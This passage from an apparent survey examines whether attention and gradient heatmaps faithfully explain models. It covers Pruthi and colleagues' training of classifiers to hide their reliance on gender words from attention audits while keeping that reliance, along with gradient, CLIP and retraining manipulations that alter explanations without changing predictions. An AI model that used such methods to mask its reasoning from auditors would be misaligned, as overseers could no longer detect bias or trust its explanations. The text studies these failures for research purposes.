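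### Changing attention in language models

Transformers use dot-product attention, so its low result matters, although Wen and colleagues tested a simplified form in small classifiers. Transformers also have many attention layers, each with several heads that compute their own weights. GPT-2's smallest version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 144 sets of weights for every token. Amini and Kosseim point out that AtteFa doesn't carry over easily to transformers, because an adversary could get a high JSD by having two heads swap roles. Overwriting the weights in one layer also changes the hidden states in all later layers, which didn't happen in the single-layer models of 2019.

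Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models (about 1 and 3 billion parameters) depend on attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation to keep track of earlier text. They added a constant δ of up to 2 to the attention score of each such token before the softmax in every layer and head. They report that this raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24%.

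The outcome barely improved. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant effect. OPT gained about 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost about 0.3 at 40 to 90, which Dangal and Shakya count as roughly zero overall. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from two random seeds. They conclude that function words matter because of what their hidden states contain, not because of how much attention they receive.

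The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They checked the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, not at the longer distances where they report no benefit. The size of the change is also puzzling. Adding 2 to a token's score before the softmax multiplies its unnormalized weight by 7.4, so function words that had 30% of a head's attention should end up with 76%. Their starting value for OPT, 0.0113, is the same as their average for all tokens at that distance, so the 16% may not measure function words alone.

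The outcome measure is unclear too. The outcome is reported in points of "degradation", which the paper defines only as the decline of attention with distance. If the same definition applies here, we can't tell from the experiment what happened to the predictions.

In a separate test, the models had to pick out the right name from four similar facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict, but attention declined more steeply in LLaMA-1B, which also did worse. The change in OPT's results with distance is better evidence for their point. Its success rate rose from 36.0% at 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80 while its average attention fell, though the spacing between the facts also changed.

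Other interventions on attention have had large effects on output. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, steer a model towards a highlighted part of its prompt. A transformer computes each attention score from a query vector for the current token and a key vector for an earlier one. Li and colleagues find directions associated with relevance by comparing the keys of the same words when a question makes them relevant and when it doesn't. They strengthen the highlighted tokens' keys along those directions, in the heads where relevance makes the most difference.

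One of their tasks gives the model an old fact and a new one that contradicts it, then asks a question. For Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, putting asterisks around the highlighted text raised the score from 45.00 to 57.70, and steering raised it to 99.02. The table also includes results for random directions in place of the learned ones.

| Task, Qwen3-4B | No steering | Learned directions, selected heads | Random directions, selected heads | Random directions, no selection |
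|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting facts | 45.00 | 99.02 | 94.96 | 86.12 |
| Naming a person's occupation | 79.84 | 91.02 | 86.62 | 71.76 |
| Changing all pronouns | 90.52 | 93.26 | 88.66 | 36.95 |

So steering shows that attention weights can heavily affect a language model's output. It doesn't show that a heatmap from the unmodified model would be a faithful explanation, because it tests attention that the experimenters created.

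The two 2026 studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Dangal and Shakya directed the model's attention to words like "of" and "the", which seldom contain an answer, while in the task with conflicting facts the prompt contains the answer. Dangal and Shakya also changed every head equally. When Li and colleagues stopped selecting heads and used random directions, the model did worse on two of their three tasks than it did without steering.

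## Which manipulated attention people believe

Most evidence about heatmaps so far comes from measurements on models. Pruthi and colleagues also showed heatmaps to people and asked them whether someone's gender had influenced each prediction.

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues studied classifiers that predict people's occupations from online biographies. The classifiers correctly recognised occupations at different rates for men and women, and these gaps correlated with the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. To check what the classifiers relied on, the researchers looked at the attention on words like "she" and "he", reasoning that "the attention weights indicate which tokens are most predictive". If so, an auditor could check for gender bias by seeing whether those words are shaded in an attention map. This use of attention led Pruthi and colleagues to ask whether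 a developer could make a biased classifier pass such an audit.

They trained models to put little attention on a chosen set of words while keeping accuracy as high as possible. Unlike the adversaries of Wiegreffe and Pinter, which imitate a base model, these models learn from the correct labels.

The main task was to tell surgeons from other physicians. Over 80% of the surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues made gender an even stronger clue by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male non-surgeons. Words that indicate gender made up 6.5% of the text. The table shows the results for a BiLSTM with attention on this task and three others.

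| Task | Discouraged words | Accuracy without those words | Accuracy, ordinary and manipulated | Attention on those words, ordinary and manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | Gender words | 93.3% | 96.4%, 96.4% | 50.3%, 0.08% |
| Man or woman | Gender words | 63.3% | 100%, 100% | 96.8%, under 0.000001% |
| Film review sentiment, with a distractor sentence | The whole review | 49.1% | 76.9%, 60.6% | 77.7%, 0.04% |
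| Graduate school admission | The applicant's rank and percentile | 74.7% | 77.5%, 76.9% | 4.9%, 3.9% |

On the occupation task, attention to gender words almost disappeared but accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A model trained without those words reached 93.3%, which is about 156 fewer correct answers on the 5,037 test biographies, so the manipulated model almost certainly still uses the gender words. This is even clearer on the second task. Pruthi and colleagues assigned its labels solely by the pronouns in each biography, so a model that ignored the pronouns couldn't get every label right.

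The ordinary model's heatmap would have alerted the auditor, since the model put half of its attention on 6.5% of the words. Ordinary attention isn't always this revealing. In the previous section's beer reviews, a model that had to rely on articles gave them hardly more attention than their share of the text. But the auditor's main problem here is that an unshaded "she" can mean either that the model ignores gender or that someone trained it to appear to ignore it.

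### Where hiding the words cost accuracy

Manipulating attention didn't always preserve accuracy. In the sentiment task, Pruthi and colleagues added a random opening sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and discouraged attention to the whole review. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, so it lost about three-fifths of its advantage over a model that never saw the review.

Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, tested whether the model was too small by making the embeddings two and four times as large. The larger embeddings didn't help. In their runs, the manipulated BiLSTM averaged 65.1% at the original size and 62.3% at the largest.

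Their explanation is that the Wikipedia sentence contains no sentiment, whereas the biographies still contain clues such as the first name "Mark" when the gender words are off limits. That may explain why sentiment was harder, but not why manipulation did not reduce accuracy on the occupation task, because the model trained without gender words had the same remaining clues and reached only 93.3%.

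The transformer BERT kept its accuracy on the sentiment task at about 91% while its measured attention to the review fell to almost nothing. However, although Pruthi and colleagues blocked the review and the Wikipedia sentence from exchanging information, a special token that gathers information for the final classification could attend to both in every layer. They told Habacker and colleagues that they had manipulated and measured that token's attention only in the last of the twelve layers. The token could therefore have collected the sentiment in an earlier layer, where an auditor might still find it.

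Pruthi and colleagues call the sentiment task the only outlier, but the BiLSTM on the admissions task looks like another. Its attention on rank and percentile barely changed in the run shown in the table. When they penalized that attention more strongly, it fell below 0.01%, but accuracy also fell to 74.2%, slightly lower than without the words. This model may have stopped using those words, in which case its heatmap was accurate.

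### What three readers believed

For the human study, Pruthi and colleagues recruited three graduate students who were proficient in English and didn't know about the work. Each student saw 50 predictions from the occupation task with the original attention, 50 with attention from the kind of adversary Wiegreffe and Pinter trained, and 50 with the new manipulated attention. All three models were about 96% accurate.

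For every example, the participants said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated to what extent the highlighted words captured the factors behind the model's predictions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly).

| Attention shown | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Average trust, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 3.00 |
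| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| New manipulated attention | 0% | 2.67 |

Both kinds of manipulation hid the role of gender, but only the new one looked credible. The adversary's KL term usually drove all the attention onto a single uninformative token, which nobody would believe identifies a physician. The new method discourages attention only to the gender words, so the attention can move to words that help with the task. In the biography "Ms. X practices medicine and specializes in urological surgery", it can move to "medicine", which gives readers a sensible explanation that leaves out the role of gender.

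The adversary's low trust score shows that people can recognise a sufficiently bad heatmap, but they may still miss an unfaithful one.

### How much the small study shows

The trust scores are averages of ratings from only three participants. The original attention's 3.00 means that its ratings add up to 9, and the new attention's 2.67 means that its ratings add up to 8. One participant changing one rating by one point would close this gap, so it is too small to show that people trust the original more. The adversary's 1.00 means that all three participants gave it the lowest possible rating.

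The gap between 1.00 and 2.67 is more convincing. At least two of the three raters must have rated the new attention higher than the adversary's. But even if all three did, three people with no preference would all favor the same one by chance one time in four.

The answers about gender were very consistent. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.97, which for these answers means the participants disagreed on only one or two examples. They probably followed a simple rule, such as answering "yes" whenever a gender word was shaded. The instructions encouraged this by describing the highlighted words as those thought to be responsible for the prediction. If so, the 0% mostly reflects the loss of shading on gender words, which we already knew about from the attention weights.

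The "no" answer was worded "No, I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction", which is a weaker statement than that gender played no part. The study also had no condition without highlighting, so we can't tell whether the manipulated heatmaps removed a suspicion or just failed to create one.

We also don't know how many of the "yes" answers were right. Gender may have changed some predictions, slightly shifted the scores of others and made no difference to the rest. The experimenters could have checked by swapping "Ms." and "Mr." in each biography and comparing the model's scores.

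Larger studies with other kinds of explanation support the basic finding. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they trusted a model enough to deploy it for bail decisions. The model used race and gender, the two features the students had most often said it should not use. Some students saw the model's actual rules, and the others saw one of three simplified sets of rules that agreed with its decisions at least 97% of the time.

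Only 9.1% of the students who saw the actual rules trusted the model. Among those who saw simplified rules that left out race and gender but included past jail time and missed court dates, which the students considered relevant, 88% did. The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference is very large. Leaving out race and gender seems to have mattered most, since 70% trusted the model when the rules left out all four features, and 10% did when they included all four.

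In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) recruited 600 people to decide whether biographies from the same collection belonged to professors or teachers, with a recommendation from an AI model. The recommendations were identical across three groups. One group saw highlights from a model that used gendered words, another saw highlights from a model that used task-relevant words, and the third saw no highlights. Both sets of highlights were faithful, because the models were simple enough for their workings to be read directly.

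When people saw gendered words highlighted, they considered the model less fair and overrode its recommendations more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's article about the study. But they were no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. So even an accurate heatmap mostly helped people decide whether to be suspicious of the model, not which of its answers to reject.

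Their suspicion also depends on recognising the problem. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues showed people loan predictions from models biased against women. Explanations helped them notice the bias when the model used gender itself, but not when it used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted the biased predictions more often. A developer might not need to manipulate the attention if the model can use a less obvious word instead.

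### Why low attention did not mean low reliance

Pruthi and colleagues investigated how the discouraged words still affected the prediction. They took manipulated models from the man-or-woman task, set the remaining attention on gender words to zero, and ran them again. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. Accuracy fell to about 50% for a model that applies attention directly to the word embeddings, which is chance level because the two labels are equally common.

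In the BiLSTM, information about the pronouns had reached other hidden states before the model applied attention. The other words can't explain the result, since a BiLSTM trained without pronouns was right only 63.3% of the time. This model's attention to pronouns was already below a millionth of a percent, and setting those weights to zero hardly changed anything. Every number in an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so a state can't easily be large enough to make up for such a tiny weight.

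The embedding model can't pass information between words, but it can make the embeddings larger. Manipulation lowered its attention to gender words from 99.2% to 0.8%, while its accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.2%. A word contributes its attention weight times its push, so a pronoun with a weight of 0.5 and a push of 4 contributes 2.0, and so does one with a weight of 0.01 and a push of 200. The heatmap would show the second pronoun as almost irrelevant, but setting its weight to zero would remove its whole contribution.

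The embeddings of the gender words grew considerably during training, but only in the embedding model. Attention and push depend on different directions in the embedding, so one can rise while the other falls. Training can give a pronoun a low attention score while the pronoun still pushes the model strongly towards one answer.

In the embedding model, a heatmap of attention weight times push would reveal the pronouns. In the BiLSTM, it would highlight other positions, because their hidden states contain the pronoun's information. Swapping the pronouns in the input and checking whether the score changes would work for both models.

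Models may also work around the manipulation in other ways. Pruthi and colleagues also manipulated models that produce sequences, on tasks such as copying or reversing the input, and found that the workaround depended on the random seed. Some models attended one or two positions away from the right token, and others put all their attention on the first hidden state.

They ran the zeroing test only on the man-or-woman task, not on the occupation models the participants saw. The occupation BiLSTM has the same design and also gave gender words almost no attention, so it probably works the same way.

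### The reproduction

Habacker and colleagues published their reproduction in *ReScience C* in May 2021. They repeated three of the four classification tasks with five random seeds each, but couldn't repeat the admissions task because the reference letters are private. Each cell gives the ordinary model first and the manipulated one second.

| BiLSTM task | Accuracy, original study | Accuracy, reproduction | Attention on discouraged words, original study | Attention on discouraged words, reproduction |
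|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 96.4%, 96.4% | 96.7%, 96.6% | 50.3%, 0.08% | 44.1%, 3.70% |
| Man or woman | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 96.8%, under 0.000001% | 95.5%, 0.07% |
| Sentiment with a distractor | 76.9%, 60.6% | 75.9%, 65.1% | 77.7%, 0.04% | 81.5%, 0.99% |

The accuracies match closely except for the manipulated sentiment model, which was somewhat more accurate this time. In every task, more attention remained on the discouraged words than in the original. On the occupation task, they received 3.70% of the attention, about 46 times the original figure but still less than the 6.5% that gender words would get if attention were spread evenly. With a stronger penalty, their share fell to 0.015% and accuracy was 96.5%.

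For these models, Habacker and colleagues used the original code, so they would have repeated any mistakes in it. They also wrote their own version of the BERT model, which gave similar results on both biography tasks. On the sentiment task, though, its accuracy fell from about 91% to about 86% under the stronger penalty, a drop that didn't appear with the original code.

The researchers decided not to repeat the human study because they thought such a small sample would add nothing to the results, though a larger one would have.

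## Gradient heatmaps that change while the prediction stays

A model's gradient can change a lot while its output barely changes, if someone slightly alters the input or retrains the model. Nobody can overwrite the gradient the way Jain and Wallace overwrote attention weights, because a model has only one gradient for a given input.

Most of this research uses image classifiers. A gradient heatmap shades each pixel by how much a small change in that pixel would change the predicted class's score.

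### A ripple in the output

Take a model with a single input x and the output

f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(1000x).

The sine is always between −1 and 1, so the output never differs from x by more than 0.001, and a graph of f looks like a straight line. But the slope is 1 + cos(1000x), which varies between 0 and 2. At x = 0 the slope is 2, and at x = π/1000, or about 0.00314, it is 0. The model appears to respond strongly to its input at one point and not at all at a point very close by.

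The ripple changes the slope by its height times its frequency, which is 0.001 × 1000 = 1. Halving the height and doubling the frequency would make the ripple even harder to notice in the output without changing its effect on the slope.

With two inputs, the ripple can change the heatmap while the output stays the same. If the output is x + y + 0.001 · sin(1000x), then at (0, 0) the output is 0 and the gradient is (2, 1), so the heatmap shades x twice as heavily as y. At (π/1000, −π/1000) the output is also 0, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the heatmap leaves x blank.

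Both heatmaps are correct for tiny changes. But if x rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.098 to 0.102 from any starting point. Someone looking at a heatmap probably wants to know about changes of that size, and neither heatmap shows their effect correctly.

### Altered photos

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou took 512 ImageNet photos that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly and searched for altered copies that looked the same and kept the same predicted label but had different heatmaps. They tested plain gradients and two other methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to an image with its response to a reference image.

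Even random noise changed the heatmaps a lot. When every pixel was randomly moved up or down by 8 (presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255), on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes of the same maximum size had a much larger effect on the heatmaps, without significantly changing the network's confidence. In a photo of a trailer truck, for example, the shading moved to a cloud above the truck.

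The 30% figure overstates the harm done by noise. If importance shifts from one pixel to its neighbour, the overlap falls but the heatmap looks much the same. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact, and that how far a heatmap's centre moved was a better guide to how different it looked. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate, perhaps because averaging gradients along a path smooths out some of their fluctuations.

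They also tested explanations that list the training images with the most influence on a prediction. In a classifier for roses and sunflowers, deliberate changes to the input image left, on average, only two of the original top five training images in the top five.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the heatmaps to the network rather than to a fault in the gradient method. Each heatmap correctly shows the network's sensitivity at the photo it was computed for, whether original or altered. A heatmap of one photo therefore may not hold for a nearly identical photo.

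### Curvature and smoothing

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images to make each one's heatmap resemble that of another, randomly chosen image. They tested six explanation methods on 100 ImageNet images each. In one illustration, a photo of a dog gets the heatmap of a cat. VGG-16 classified every altered image the same way as the original, and its output vector typically moved by a distance of only about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

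Their explanation is geometric. All the images that get the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, much as all points at the same altitude form a contour line on a map. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. To change the heatmap but not the score, one has to move along the surface to a place where it faces another way. If that place is nearby, the surface must bend sharply. They prove that

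‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀).

Here p and p₀ are two nearby images with the same score, h is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance between the images along the surface, and λ_max is the largest curvature in the area. A circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree, while moving 0.016 along a circle of radius 0.01 turns it by about 90 degrees. In the ripple example with two inputs, the contour is a wavy line that in places bends as sharply as a circle of radius 0.0016.

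The right-hand side of the formula describes where the curvature comes from. Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU's kink at zero creates sharp corners in the surface, where the curvature is infinite. The softplus function, (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx)), is a rounded version of ReLU, and a smaller β makes it rounder. The constant C depends on the network's weights.

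Scaling the gradient to length 1 removes differences in overall brightness, which don't change the heatmap's pattern. In a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w · x), the gradient is always a multiple of w, so however sharply H curves, the heatmap can only get brighter or darker or change sign.

The bound is only an upper limit on how much the heatmap can change, since a sharply curved surface allows the heatmap to change but doesn't force it to. The proof covers only gradients, although the experiments also manipulated other methods.

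To counter this manipulation, Dombrowski and colleagues leave the model unchanged but compute the heatmap from a copy that uses softplus, with β around 1, instead of ReLU. This largely restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images, and the smoothed heatmaps were also harder to manipulate directly. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages heatmaps over several noisy copies of an image, worked about as well but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

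In the ripple example, averaging the slope over a stretch of length 0.1 always gives a value between 0.98 and 1.02. This average is more useful to someone interested in input changes of about 0.1, but it doesn't describe the slope at the input itself. Smoothing with softplus also produces the heatmap from a slightly different network than the one that makes the prediction.

So the ripple model's slope is 0, 1 or 2, depending on the point and the size of the change considered. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods that score each input feature, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that such scores are meaningful only relative to choices like these, and that researchers should report these choices with the heatmap.

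### Retrained models

A developer who controls the model can change its heatmaps by training it further, without altering any images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned trained image classifiers to produce misleading heatmaps while keeping their accuracy. One of the methods they targeted was Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's layers to find the image regions that matter to the prediction.

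They recognised that retraining might also have changed what the model relies on, in which case the new heatmap could be accurate. The models' similar accuracy can't rule this out, so they added a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of their importance on a heatmap and tracks how the prediction changes.

Retraining can change a model's gradients greatly without changing its outputs on real images. Suppose that two pixels, x and y, have the same value in every real image. Then three models with the outputs x, y and 101x − 100y give the same answer for every real image, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (101, −100). Each gradient is faithful to its own model.

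*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives the general result. If the real data lie on a smooth surface within the space of all possible inputs, a function defined on that surface can be extended to the whole space with any derivatives perpendicular to the surface. In the example, the surface is the line x = y. Raising both pixels by 1 raises the output by 1 in all three models, because the input stays on the line. Raising only one pixel moves the input off the line, where the data don't constrain the model.

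The theorem shows that such functions exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. It also assumes that images lie exactly on a surface, while real photos probably only lie close to one. Still, a heatmap that treats pixels separately depends heavily on how the model responds to images unlike any real one, and normal accuracy tests don't check those responses.

Researchers have also misled explainers such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance from the model's outputs on many altered inputs.

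### Heatmaps in vision-language models

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, May 2026) extended this work to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP computes a summary vector for the whole image and a vector for each patch. The prediction is the text whose vector is most similar to the summary vector. The heatmap shades each patch by how similar its vector is to a text vector.

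These heatmaps aren't gradients and don't directly measure what affects the output. The patch vectors can therefore change without much effect on the summary vector, even if the output has no small, rapid variations as the input changes.

Babadi and Karimipour altered images to shift the heatmap towards an unrelated concept such as "ground". The first number in each cell is the overlap between the most heavily shaded patches before and after the alteration, meaning the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The second is the largest change in the probability of any label.

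| CLIP version | ImageNet | Flickr30k | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.487, 0.004 | 0.841, 0.000 | 0.611, 0.000 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.450, 0.004 | 0.867, 0.000 | 0.556, 0.000 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.551, 0.000 | 0.727, 0.000 | 0.583, 0.000 |

An overlap of 0.450 means about 62% of the top patches stayed the same. On Flickr30k, between 84% and 93% did. The heatmaps for some images changed more. For a photo of an airplane, the overlap dropped to 0.225.

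A probability change of 0.004 may be enough to change the predicted label. Babadi and Karimipour also ran ordinary attacks designed to change the label, and these succeeded with maximum probability changes of only 0.0014 to 0.0061, presumably because CLIP's probability was spread thinly over many labels. The prediction is therefore least certain to have stayed the same in the two results with the lowest overlap. Among the results where the largest change rounds to 0.000, the lowest overlap is 0.551, which means about 71% of the top patches remained top patches.

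Another test raises doubts about how much of the shift was deliberate. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of their objective that targets the heatmap, the heatmap should have changed less. According to their table, it changed more, with an overlap of 0.724 compared with 0.786 for the full objective. Their text describes the opposite, so the table may contain an error. The study shows that CLIP's heatmaps can change while its prediction stays the same, but the study's averages don't support the claim that explanations can be "arbitrarily manipulated".

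### Adversarial training as a remedy

Smoothing changes only the heatmap. Another approach is to train a network that has better heatmaps to begin with, usually through adversarial training, which is designed to make a classifier resist small malicious changes to its input. For each training image, the procedure looks for the change that increases the loss most without changing any pixel by more than a limit ε, then trains the network on the altered image. This method is unrelated to the attention adversaries of Wiegreffe and Pinter.

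This training penalises changes in the output, not in the slope. In the example with one input, changing x by 0.01 moves the output by 0.01 without the ripple and by at most 0.012 with it. The training would therefore probably do little to remove the ripple, even though the ripple makes the slope vary between 0 and 2.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, March 2026) compared the effects of ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The datasets were FMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photos) and ImageNette (ten easy classes from ImageNet). The heatmap measures are averages over 1,000 test images that all three versions of the network classified correctly. The table gives the results for plain gradients, with the training methods in the order listed above.

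| Dataset | Accuracy | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Output-side instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness in a deletion test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 89.9%, 79.9%, 80.3% | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9%, 80.5%, 80.8% | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 |
| ImageNette | 96.3%, 70.8%, 66.6% | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 |

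Adversarial training made the heatmaps much sparser on the first two datasets, with most of the shading in fewer pixels. It also made them more stable when the experimenters added noise to the image. On ImageNette, where ε was much smaller, sparsity hardly changed. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on the first two datasets and by over 25 on ImageNette.

Output-side instability is the change in the heatmap divided by the change in the model's output scores. It rose with adversarial training on all three datasets, and Bhusal and colleagues infer that adversarially trained models can give different explanations even when the output barely changes. Surviving ripples would have this effect. But the ratio also rises if the output becomes steadier, which is the aim of adversarial training. Suppose noise changes an ordinary model's heatmap by 20% and its scores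 by 2, and an adversarially trained model's heatmap by 10% and its scores by 0.5. The ratio doubles from 10 to 20, although the second heatmap changed half as much. The improved stability under noise suggests that steadier output explains at least part of the result.

The blurring block reversed most of the increase on FMNIST and ImageNette, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues also argue mathematically that low curvature makes heatmaps stable. Their argument covers only one-layer models, in which the pattern of a gradient heatmap can't change anyway.

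### Why the heatmaps become sparse

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (October 2026) explained the sparsity mathematically in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. A linear model shows the basic idea. If its gradient is (3, −1, 0) and an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the attacker can change the output by at most 3ε + ε + 0 = 4ε. For any linear model, this maximum is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, known as its ℓ₁ norm. A model that has to withstand such attacks therefore benefits from a small ℓ₁ norm.

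Penalizing the ℓ₁ norm tends to produce zeros. Suppose two pixels carry the same signal, the first twice as strongly, and a model with weights w₁ and w₂ needs 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 to classify well.

- With weights of (1, 0), the ℓ₁ norm is 1.
- With weights of (0.8, 0.4), the ℓ₁ norm is 1.2.

The ℓ₁ penalty favours the first solution, which ignores the weaker pixel. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the damage would depend on the Euclidean length of the gradient. The gradient's length is 1 for the first solution and 0.89 for the second, so the model would use both pixels.

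Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for two-layer ReLU networks. As the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach (at least along a subsequence) a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it is one that minimises

(the average ℓ₁ norm of the gradient) + α × (a measure of the network's complexity),

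where α is a positive constant. The proof uses a close variant of adversarial training and assumes that training finds the best solution. It doesn't cover the deep networks whose heatmaps people usually look at.

In experiments with ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 models trained on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the ℓ₁ norm of the gradients and made them sparser. One measure of sparsity, the share of values below a threshold, would also rise if the whole gradient shrank. But Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size, rose as well, so the relative sizes of the gradient's values must have changed.

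As the explanation predicts, Hoyer sparsity didn't rise when Lunk and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change. How sparse a heatmap looks therefore depends partly on which kind of attack the developer defended against.

### Is a cleaner heatmap more faithful?

People prefer the cleaner heatmaps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate heatmaps for FMNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement that the heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the blurring block. Trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively.

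This improvement hardly showed up in the deletion test. With plain gradients, adversarial training changed faithfulness by −0.01 on FMNIST, 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0 on ImageNette. With integrated gradients, faithfulness rose by 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette but fell by 0.01 on FMNIST. So the plain-gradient heatmaps that the students saw became more plausible but not much more faithful. Trust rose by about a point even though the adversarially trained models were less accurate on both datasets.

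A sparse heatmap can still be faithful. In the two-pixel example, the model with weights (1, 0) doesn't use the second pixel, so a heatmap that leaves it blank is correct. The same heatmap would be wrong for the model with weights (0.8, 0.4), which uses both pixels. Adversarial training produces a different model that may use fewer pixels, so its heatmap doesn't explain the original model's decisions.

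Adversarial training does not stop a developer from manipulating the heatmaps either. Heo and colleagues also applied their retraining to a classifier undergoing adversarial training, and the classifier kept its accuracy on both normal and attacked images.

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the separate problem that a very stable heatmap can still point to a misleading region. The heatmap may misrepresent the model, or the model may really rely on something irrelevant, such as the background. In the second case the heatmap is faithful and useful, because it reveals a flaw in the model.

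Chen and colleagues add a penalty to adversarial training when the Grad-CAM heatmap differs from a mask of the region that should matter. This may well teach the model to use that region, but the model could also reduce the penalty by changing its heatmap more than its reasoning, which is what Heo and colleagues retrained their models to do. A heatmap that highlights the right region is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses that region if the model was trained this way. Chen and colleagues also report better results on tests of how well the highlighted regions account for the prediction. These results are more relevant evidence because the tests don't use the mask.

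## Explainers trained in a game against an opponent

A gradient heatmap is calculated separately from the prediction, which is one reason the heatmap can change while the prediction stays the same. Selective rationalisation makes the explanation a step in the prediction. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a text, called the rationale, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone.

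Some versions add a third network as an opponent during the explainer's training, to improve the explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's attention adversary instead tests the explanation of a model that has already been trained.

### Two networks with one goal

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the method and tested it on beer reviews, in which people rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. Training uses only the ratings, so nobody tells the selector which words to choose. For each review, the two networks jointly minimise

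(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words).

The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, the penalty for a six-word phrase in the middle of a review is 0.0018 + 0.0012 = 0.0030. Six isolated words have twelve switches instead of two, so their penalty is 0.0090.

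In 994 of the reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence was about. Lei and colleagues calculated precision, the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. They compared their selector with an attention model and with an SVM, a simpler classifier based on single words and word pairs. Each method selected 13 to 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other aspects.

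| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The selector did best on all three aspects. But this measure only checks the topic, so a full stop counts as correct if it comes from the right sentence.

The design guarantees that unselected words never reach the predictor, whereas in an LSTM with attention their information can leak through neighbouring hidden states. But the selector reads the whole review, and its choice of words can also pass information to the predictor.

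### The punctuation code

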